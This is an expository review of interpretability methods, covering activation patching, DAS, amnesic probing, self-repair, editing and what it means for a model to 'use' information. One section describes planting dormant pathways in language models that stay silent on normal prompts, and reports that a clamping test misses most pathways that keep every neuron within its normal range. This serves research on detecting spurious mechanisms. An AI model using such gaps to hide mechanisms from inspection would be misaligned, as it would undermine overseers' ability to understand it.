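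Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole state. In the small network, which is linear, the sum is exact. Patching the three directions changes the output by +4, +4 and −4, which add up to the whole state's +4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction. A large effect doesn't necessarily mean that the part isolates the information more cleanly.

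They then tested whether the training goal causes the excess. The usual goal for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a set of film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way just before the output had three times the effect of switching the whole input. When they changed only the goal, so that training aimed for the effect the network itself produces, the result came close to that effect across fourteen models. At most sites inside the network, the usual DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and it found effects at some sites where the whole-state patch had no significant effect.

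Patching along a direction can exceed the natural effect simply by pushing the state too far, without activating a hidden pathway. This can happen even just before the output, where little is left for a patch to activate. Copying the whole state at one position is an imperfect reference, since the copied state may not fit the states at other positions. But it involves no training, so it can't have been optimized to use an unusual route.

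### Planting silent pathways

In an ordinary model nobody knows which patches work through hidden pathways, so nobody can tell how well a test detects them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

**a = max(0, u·x − b)**

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u·x on any prompt in the study. The unit is therefore exactly zero on every prompt, and the model answers as before, but an intervention can push u·x above b and activate it.

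Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, some on the unmodified models. They tested the planted pathways on two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off. If the intervention had produced the intended answer and the answer changed back with the units off, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

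They then compared ways of detecting these cases by AUROC, which here measures how often a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 1 and 3, and two genuine ones score 2 and 4. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in only one of the four pairs (3 against 2), so the AUROC is 0.25. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

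An obvious score is the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state. On the gender task, this and a related distance measure had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the state can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger shift. Reversing the score would not make it reliable, because on the agreement task the AUROCs in the two Pythia models were close to 0.5.

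Their own test records the range of each later MLP neuron's activation in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the intervention with each of these neurons clamped to its range. The score is how much clamping reduces the logit difference, divided by the typical logit difference in natural runs. In the three-unit network of Grant and colleagues, clamping would hold unit 3 at 0, so B₁ would no longer flip. It would leave unit 1 at 0.25, which is within its range for class A, so B₂ would still flip.

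| Planted pathway | AUROC of the clamping test |
|---|---|
| New units, or existing neurons pushed outside their normal range | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| 128 existing neurons, each within its normal range, in the three larger models | 0.39 to 0.70 |

The high scores partly follow from the test's design, because clamping newly added units does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The second row is a harder test because only the combination of neuron values is unnatural. A version that first moved the later states towards nearby natural ones raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on most of these tasks, but it still did no better than chance on the gender task in Qwen.

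The experiment also confirmed that DAS finds and uses hidden pathways when they are available. On the gender task, DAS was trained on models with pathways that push single units outside their normal range. These pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference in 81% to 100% of its successes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural states in later layers during training cut this share of successes from nearly all to less than 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of pairs.

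### What the clamping test found in ordinary models

Liu and Chen then ran the test on the unmodified models and added the names task for three of the four. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For the usual kinds of patching, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task.

They also tried a restricted form of DAS that cannot use the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions along which the states vary most. If the genuine information lies in the excluded directions, any remaining success must come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded only the DAS direction and the single most variable direction, the restricted form succeeded 2,232 times and none of the successes was suspicious, so the genuine information there probably extends beyond the excluded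 directions.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result on the agreement task, where about 30% of successes were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155 in two versions of the restricted search). All the suspicious successes came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Clamping can also make later layers behave differently, which would exaggerate how much the answer depends on the clamped neurons.

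The near-absence of suspicious cases in GPT-2 and Pythia doesn't rule out hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The test would therefore almost always miss a real pathway that keeps every neuron in range. It could also miss one that runs through attention heads or other token positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last position. Nor do results from planted pathways show how often such pathways arise in ordinary training.

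### "Can drive the output" and "drives it in normal operation"

If patching or pushing a state changes the output in a controlled way, the state can drive the output. This is true even if the effect runs through a hidden pathway, and it is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. Showing how the network normally produces its answer requires evidence from values the state takes on natural inputs.

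Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that earlier researchers had found to be active for people, films and places the model doesn't know. Adding the feature's direction at about twice the size of the whole state made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities. But when Che and Li set the feature to values within its natural range, the model declined barely more often. Copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference between the two questions. The feature can cause refusals, but at its natural values it accounts for little of this behaviour.

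Even a highly specific effect doesn't show that steering recreates a natural state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested steering vectors that were meant to represent a task and were much larger than natural changes in the models' states. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of four other directions of the same size exceeded 0.09. But when the researchers kept the task and swapped its output labels, the unedited model followed the new labels, while the effect of steering did not reverse. The vector therefore did not act like a natural representation of the task, which the model would have combined with the new labels.

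Even with natural values, researchers can either add the information or remove it. Che and Li did both with a direction that separates known from unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect and removing it a weak one, while in Gemma 2 2B removal had the stronger effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain why such results can differ in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Suppose the output is M × R, where M is the patched component and R is the rest of the network, and both are 1 on one input and 0 on another. Setting M to 0 on the first input changes the output from 1 to 0, but setting it to 1 on the second changes nothing, because R is still 0. The effect of patching M therefore depends on R, and this interaction tends to grow with the distance between the original and patched values.

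Some researchers try to keep the whole patched state natural. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a separate model on a language model's states and uses it to bring steered states back towards the natural region. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that keeps each patched state near the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties made the patched states more natural without lowering accuracy. Both methods bring the state at the patched site closer to natural states, but Liu and Chen's results show that closeness there does not guarantee a natural mechanism.

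An effect is stronger evidence about normal operation if it appears at natural values, is no larger than the natural difference between the inputs, and persists when later neurons stay within their normal ranges. The suspicious successes in Qwen fail the last test, so for now they show only that the patched directions can change the verb. The GPT-2 and Pythia results pass it, which makes it more likely that those patches work through the models' normal mechanisms, although a pathway that combines ordinary neuron values in an unusual way could still explain them.

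## Does information count as used if it matters only in some layers?

An intervention's effect depends on the layer where it is made, even when the effect comes from the model's normal mechanism. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running state that is passed to the next layer, so information can stay in that state long after the last component that needed it. Erasing a property can therefore do great damage at one layer and none at the next.

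Suppose a network has six layers and a state of three numbers, (z, u, y). The values z and u are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and y starts at 0. Layer 4 adds z × u to y, the other layers change nothing, and the output is y. When z = u = 1, the output is 1. We can erase z by setting it to 0 in the state entering a layer, which affects that layer and all later ones, or only in the copy that one layer reads.

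| Layer | Can a probe read z from the state entering it? | Output after erasing z from that state | Output after hiding z from that layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 6 | yes | 1 | 1 |

Layer 2 does nothing with z, but erasing z before layer 2 still destroys the output because layer 4 then receives a state without it. Similarly, if erasing a property at layer 3 of a real model causes a loss, some computation after that point depended on the information, but not necessarily the one in layer 3. From layer 5 on, z is still perfectly decodable but no longer used.

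If erasing the information causes no loss, the information may be unused from that point on, as z is here. But the model may have a second copy elsewhere, such as at another token position, or later layers may rebuild the information from what remains.

Restoring information has a similar limit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a state copied from a clean run already contains the results of all the layers before it. Patching it in can therefore restore the correct answer even if the decisive step happened much earlier.

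### Grammatical number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found information in BERT that can still be decoded after the model last uses it. They gave the model sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", with the verb hidden, and checked whether it gave a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". To predict the right form, BERT has to carry the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", to the position of the verb.

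A linear probe could decode the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but erasing it at the noun's position lowered accuracy on the verb only up to layer 8. In later layers, the noun's number is therefore decodable at that position but not used to choose the verb. It might still matter for another output, such as BERT's prediction of the noun itself.

At the verb's position the pattern was reversed. A probe could decode the number there by the middle layers, but erasing it lowered accuracy only after layer 9. When it was erased earlier, later layers could presumably still get it from other positions. Consistent with this, accuracy fell only where the erasure also kept later probes from decoding the number at the verb.

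Lasri and colleagues used the same iterative projection as the original amnesic probing, so they may also have damaged information other than number. But BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs, and projecting out the verb's directions at the noun's position did no harm. So removing directions is not enough by itself to cause the loss.

### Two copies

Suppose a network stores its input x, which is 0 or 1, in two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit holds 1.

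| Input | Patch | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | A from input 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B from input 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | both from input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | A from input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | B from input 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On input 1, removing both copies destroys the output, but removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one unit at a time would call both unused.

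The last two rows add patching in the other direction, which is one remedy that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. On input 0, putting a 1 into either unit changes the output. If the network needed both units to hold 1, removing the 1 from either unit would change the output, but inserting a 1 into only one of them would not, as with the product M × R in the previous section. Researchers rarely know in advance which case they are in, so they have reason to try both directions.

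The other remedy is to test every pair of sites, but the number of tests grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and even testing all of them may not be enough because a model may have more than two copies of the information.

BERT's handling of grammatical number is redundant across layers. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun in a single layer, accuracy hardly changed, whichever layer they chose. Blocking the same attention throughout layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10%. Stopping every token from attending to the noun in layers 2 to 8 lowered it by up to about 40%. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other tokens, and no single layer is essential for moving it.

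### Part of speech, layer by layer

Elazar and colleagues also applied amnesic probing to each layer of BERT in turn, again comparing the losses with those from removing random directions.

When the word to predict was visible in the input, a probe could read coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Erasing part of speech lowered word accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points, and slightly improved it at some other layers. When the word was hidden, erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. In neither setting would choosing the layer with the most accurate probe have identified the layer where erasure did the most damage.

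Phrase boundaries seemed unused in the last layer when words were visible, but when words were hidden, erasing the boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers. Erasing phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and erasing phrase ends mattered most at layer 6.

Elazar and colleagues then trained new probes on the layers after each erasure to measure how much information came back. With visible words, erasing part of speech at any of the first seven layers left later probes only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy, while erasing it in the upper layers left them 17 to 46 points below. With hidden words, BERT failed to recover only when the erasure was in the lower layers. After erasure at layer 2, no later probe did better than 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class.

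A plausible reason for the difference is that later layers can work out a visible word's part of speech again from its identity, which is still in the state, while a hidden word's part of speech has to come from the context. Such recovery would explain why early erasure does little harm for visible words, and also the dip between layers 3 and 12 for hidden words. If layer 12's output needs part of speech, the information must also matter in the layers just before it, so the smaller loss from erasing it there suggests that BERT rebuilds it.

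Recovery is hard to interpret, however, because the eraser removes only linear information, and a later layer may turn leftover nonlinear information back into a linear form. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special tokens untouched, and these could have carried a copy of the erased information.

The size and position of the peaks also depend on the eraser. The 41 points at layer 11 are probably an overestimate, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found smaller losses with gentler methods. In the *LEACE* rerun, the paper's own eraser had only a mild effect until layer 8, which supports the location. The rerun with iterative projection did not support it.

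### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. Researchers measure this by comparing the component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's logit, with all later components held at their normal values. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

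In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each attention layer and each MLP in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and measured the logit of the model's top answer on 1,209 factual prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because an ablation can also disrupt later components that depend on the missing one.

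When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

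Another component takes over the work only in the first response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain the second with an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one reads it and subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net increase of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and later layers appear to have repaired 70% of the damage, even though there is no backup. The 0.3x drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the first component.

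Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several model families and measured the effects on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete on average, and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, the same step through which entropy neurons act. Suppose the state is (4, 3) and normalisation divides it by its length, which is 5. If the right answer's logit is 10 times the first number of the result, the logit is 8. Removing a head that contributes 1 to the first number of the original state leaves (3, 3). The logit would fall to 6 if the divisor stayed at 5, but the new state's length is 4.24, so the logit falls only to 7.07. The smaller divisor restores more than half of the head's direct effect.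 In real models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

Self-repair makes it unclear what "used" should mean for a single component. In the names task, some heads copy the right name to the output, and when researchers ablate them, backup heads in later layers start to copy it instead. The ablation correctly shows that the model can do without the first heads, but their direct effect on the output shows that they supply the name in a normal run.

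Self-repair usually weakens the evidence for a component without hiding it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that even 30% of a large effect is normally easy to detect. Self-repair matters more for components near the threshold for inclusion, because the amount of repair may determine whether researchers include them.

Something similar happens in newer models even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running state in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, and in some directions the cancellation was complete. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, so for vectors of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

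Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. Some of what a layer writes is therefore available to only one later layer before it disappears, and a test two layers on will miss it. This correction may help explain why steering a single layer sometimes fails. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that after one layer of a language model was steered along a probe's direction, probes on later layers detected the change for only a few layers. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

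### Erasing a property at every layer

If later layers can rebuild an erased property, researchers can erase it again at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer's states, applies it, runs the next layer on the altered states, fits a new eraser to that layer's output, and so on to the last layer. Erasers fitted to a run without erasure could fail, because each erasure changes the states in later layers.

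Iterative projection does too much damage to be used on every layer of a model, and earlier amnesic probing was limited to one layer at a time. The LEACE eraser does less damage, so the researchers could use it to remove part-of-speech information from every layer. They measured the models' prediction error in bits per byte and compared it with that of a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

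| Model | No intervention | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions at every layer did little harm, while scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the error in every model. This is good evidence that the models depend on linearly encoded part of speech, or something closely tied to it, in at least one layer. But three of the four Pythia models tested did worse than the frequency baseline. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use token frequencies, so some of the damage probably has another source. A cruder erasure method raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, which shows that much of a scrubbing result can come from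 the method.

Scrubbing rules out recovery of the linear information from another position or an earlier layer, but it can't locate the layer that needs it.

### Where information is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model holds a fact helps decide where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the method of adding noise and patching from the work on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, to measure how much of the right answer's probability the MLPs around each layer could restore. They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer instead.

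The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2%.

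They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. Causal tracing tests which states carry the fact in a normal run, while editing tests where new weights can change the answer. On this account, a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that tracing effects peaked in the lowest layers of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at the subject's last token, but that editing those layers harmed the models' general abilities.

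*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, tracing and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare averages for each layer, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact.

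Probing and steering can also work best at different layers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes at each layer. They also steered the models by adding an emotion's direction to the state at each layer, then measured the emotion in the text the model wrote.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for decoding | Best layer for steering |
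|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27 is Qwen's last. Adding the direction for joy there raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much. The paper's headline figure of 26 times compares steering at layer 27 with steering at four layers together.

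The distance between the best layers for probing and steering exaggerates the contrast, because probe accuracy is often too similar across layers to single one out. At layer 20, where steering worked best, Qwen's probe had reached 95% of its highest accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found an even flatter curve on a set of factual questions. In its Llama and Qwen models, probes at every layer from three eighths of the way up had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best.

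The split isn't universal either. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training losses. In one, probing peaked at layer 8 and steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, steering was much stronger at layers 8 to 10, where probing also did well.

A probe can decode information that is present at a layer, but steering works only if later computation also responds to that information. In the six-layer network, z is as easy to decode at layer 5 as at layer 3, but changing it at layer 5 has no effect.

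### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything after this site need the information held there? | Erase or patch the information at that site | Whether there is a second copy or later layers rebuild it |
| Does the model need the information anywhere from this layer on? | Erase it at every position in this and every later layer, refitting the eraser each time | Which component needs it |
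| Does one component get the information from another? | Change only what the second component receives from the first | Whether the information also travels by other routes |
| What does a component add to the output in a normal run? | Measure its direct effect | What it contributes through later components |

The third test is path patching. Suppose A holds 1. In one network, B = 2A and the output is B. In another, B = A and the output is A + B. Both networks output 2, and patching A with 3 changes both outputs to 6. To tell the networks apart, we can patch only the connection from A to the output, while B still receives the original A. The first network's output stays at 2 because it has no such connection, and the second network's output rises to 4.

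To show that a particular layer uses a property, researchers need to remove the property only from what that layer reads. For BERT's layer 3, they would erase part of speech from that layer's input and let the original state pass on to layer 4. Elazar and colleagues instead changed the state that layer 3 passes on, so the large loss they found there is evidence about the later layers.

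## Can use be defined without reference to an output and a distribution?

A claim that a network uses some information is only definite once we name a site, a replacement, an output, a metric and a set of inputs. That is a lot to attach to an everyday word, so it is worth checking whether a simpler definition would do. There are four main candidates:

1. **Any effect:** information is used if changing it affects any output on any input.
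2. **Reading:** information is used if some component of the network reads it.
3. **Task:** information is used if it helps the network perform a task, with the task and its inputs named.
4. **Claim:** information is used, relative to a stated explanatory claim, if it has the effects that the claim predicts.

### Any output on any input

The any-effect definition covers every output and every input, so we don't have to choose among them. It gives the right answer for the adding network's unit A, which an engineer could safely delete.

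In a trained network, removing almost any direction will probably change the answer on some input, so a definition of use that requires only one such input counts nearly everything as used. Showing that a direction is unused would be informative, but testing a sample of inputs isn't enough. It would take a proof from the weights or a test of every possible input.

We would also have to choose what to replace a value with. In the adding network with the extra unit D = max(0, A + C − B), the input (1, 2, 3) gives A = 3, B = 6 and C = 3. Setting A to 9 makes D active and changes the output, so A counts as used. If we instead hold B at 6 and allow only combinations that some input produces, raising A to 5 means lowering C to 1, and the output stays at 6, so A counts as unused.

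### Read by a component

In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They distinguish two senses in which a system can actually use an internal state. The state may affect outward behaviour or other parts of the system. For example, the memory system uses information that neurons hold in working memory, even if the animal never needs to act on it.

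The reading definition adopts the second sense. Baker and colleagues point out that this sense depends on assumptions about how the system divides into parts. In a language model, a part could be an attention head, an MLP, a single neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The first step of an MLP multiplies the whole state by a large weight matrix with few exact zeros, so almost every MLP reads almost everything to some degree.

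The definition also needs a set of inputs. The switch network outputs (1 − S) × X + S × Z, and one of its units could compute S × Z. This unit has a connection to Z, but when S = 0 its result is 0 whatever Z is. The unit always reads Z if reading means having a connection, but only reads Z on inputs with S = 1 if reading means that Z affects the unit's result. The reading definition therefore replaces the network's output with a component's output and leaves the other choices open.

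### Harding's definition

The most detailed version of the task definition comes from philosophy. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three conditions that philosophers often place on representation into tests for language models. An internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

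In this framework, a task D is a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as the loss. For each input s, an upstream part of the network produces a state h(s), and a downstream part turns that state into an output. The states carry information about a property Z if Z can be decoded from them.

Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part decodes Z, so Harding uses a set of plausible probes as stand-ins for it. One might require these probes to be linear, for example, and no larger than necessary. An erasure a must then meet two conditions:

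- **Ablate:** every successful plausible probe g for Z becomes less certain. In symbols, H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))), where H is entropy.
- **Control:** for every other property Y, the successful plausible probes give approximately the same predictions as before, so the KL divergence between their old and new predictions is close to 0.

**The network uses the information about Z to perform D on input s if and only if such an erasure makes the output worse in an expected way.**

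Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb, and a probe assigns a probability of 99% to the subject being singular. An erasure that reduces this to 50% raises the probe's entropy from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. If the model's probabilities then change from 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" to 50% each, the output has become worse in the expected way. If they instead change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may also be worse, but the model still prefers the singular. Harding would not count this as evidence that the model uses grammatical number, and would suspect that the erasure had damaged something else.

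Activation patching doesn't always meet the ablate condition. Copying in the state from a sentence with a plural subject can leave the probe as certain as before, but of the wrong answer. Harding treats such changes separately, and uses those that install the correct label to test for misrepresentation. For example, if BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the represented part of speech to noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

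This example also poses a problem for the definition of use, because BERT would be using part of speech but with a wrong value, so erasing the information might improve its answer. Harding therefore suggests testing for use on inputs that the network handles correctly.

No experiment can meet the control condition literally, because erasing a word's part of speech must also change how well a probe can predict whether the word is a noun. Harding presents the definition as an ideal that experiments can approximate, and recommends controlling for the properties that appear in plausible explanations of the behaviour. Which properties those are depends on the explanations considered, so the definition is relative to a list of controlled properties as well as to a task.

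On Harding's account, use is also relative to the set of plausible probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on an object-counting task. Patching the states at object positions in the middle layers flipped the model's answer, although probes could recover little information about the count from those states. On Harding's account, a site with no successful probe has no information about the count to use. That may be right if each state indicates only that an object is present and later layers add up these signals, but it would be wrong if the states encoded the count in a form that the chosen probes couldn't read. Patching alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

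### Does training fix the task?

Harding's notion of a task owes much to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who explains representation in terms of "task functions". Roughly, a task function is an outcome that a system produces reliably under varied conditions, and that it produces because of natural selection, learning or design. An outcome can also become a task function because it has helped an organism survive.

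The history matters because it distinguishes success from failure. For example, a robot might move along a line and stop at a set point, which changes at random until the robot happens to find a charger and then becomes fixed. If a fault later makes the robot stop somewhere else, we can't tell from its current wiring whether this is a failure or a success at a new task. We can tell from its history, because finding the charger explains why it had the old setting. In Shea's theory, correct representation helps explain success at a task function, and misrepresentation helps explain failure.

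Harding keeps the idea that use is relative to a task but stipulates the task. This can be necessary even though a neural network's developers wrote down its training loss, because a modern language model is trained in several stages that don't all have the same objective.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining rewards probable continuations of a text. Later training on human feedback rewards answers for what they mean, including whether they are true. These aims can conflict, as with the prompt "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". "Italy" may be the likelier continuation in a text that repeats itself, but "France" is true. Suppose that erasing the model's stored information about Paris changes its answer from "France" to "Italy". If a model uses information when erasing it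 makes the output worse, then this model used the information when the output is scored by truth, but not when it is scored by how well it predicts the repeated text.

Prompting is a further complication because a prompt can set a task that nobody trained the model to do, without changing any weights. One could say that training established a general ability to follow prompts, and that each prompted task counts as a task function because of that ability. Harding thinks it is unclear whether learning from a prompt should count as the kind of process that establishes a task function, and notes that we may want to explain tasks that nobody optimised the model for.

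Training history can also point to a task that the network no longer performs. The neutrino network had a feature that probably helped a since-removed head predict the total amount of light. The network's history might still connect the feature with that task, but the network no longer has an output for it. Conversely, a system can put old information to a new use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and now helps people recognise written words.

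A network's training is therefore good evidence about why it contains some information and which tasks are worth testing, but it doesn't establish that any single task determines whether the network uses that information.

### Relative to a stated claim

The claim definition takes the output and the distribution from the explanation being tested. A researcher who says that BERT uses part of speech to prefer "and" to "rotate" has already named two possible outputs and a kind of input, but still has to say what intervention should change the preference and by how much.

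Egan defends a related view of the brain in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, which treats representational states as real but gives a pragmatic account of what they represent. One could similarly hold that a neural network's states and their effects are facts, while whether we describe a direction as "part of speech" depends partly on what we want to explain.

A useful claim has to predict more than that something will change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. In their example, temporarily silencing a brain region involved in zebra finch song disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. The experiment is therefore evidence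 that changing the region's activity can disrupt song, but not that birds can't sing without the region. To identify its role, researchers would need to predict which downstream activity should change and when, and what should stay the same.

The other three definitions are special cases of this one, in which the claim covers either all inputs and outputs, a single component, or performance on a task.

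### Five test cases

| Case | Any effect | Reading | Task | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that serves only later tokens | used | used | used if the task scores later tokens, not if it scores only the next one | used to predict later tokens |
| A neuron that changes only confidence | used, if probabilities count as outputs | used by the final normalisation | not used if scored by accuracy; used if scored by loss, on inputs where the neuron helps | used to set confidence, not to choose the answer |
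| A property consulted only under an absent trigger | used | connected to a component, but with no effect on it unless the trigger is present | not used on inputs without the trigger | used when the trigger is present |
| An idle late copy | not used | not used | not used | used earlier, but not at this site |
| Information whose removal improves performance | used | used | not used for that task | used, with a harmful effect on that task |

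The definitions agree only about the copy of the information in late layers, and only if that copy affects none of the network's outputs. In the counting experiments, the number of objects was easy to decode from object positions in the last layer, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer.

In the other four cases, a reader can't tell from "used" in the any-effect column whether erasing the information would lower accuracy on a particular set of inputs. The task definition lets the reader predict this, but it excludes effects that don't make performance worse.

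The last row applies to a result in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which examined neurons that respond selectively to the agent of a sentence, meaning whoever performs the action. Ablating them hurt performance in small models, but in large models the neurons interfered with the task. Under the task definition, only the small models used these neurons. But the neurons affected performance in both, and calling them "not used" in the large models would hide that their effect changed from helpful to harmful.

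The task definition is best for explaining why a network succeeds. For a general account of use, the claim definition handles all five cases with the least loss of information, but nobody can apply it to a sentence as short as "the model uses Z".

### What a claim has to state

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard for such claims based on the theory of causal inference. Researchers should state three things:

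- **The estimand:** the quantity that would answer the question, such as the average fall in accuracy when part of speech is erased.
- **The intervention class:** the changes to the network that the claim covers.
- **The equivalence class:** the explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart.

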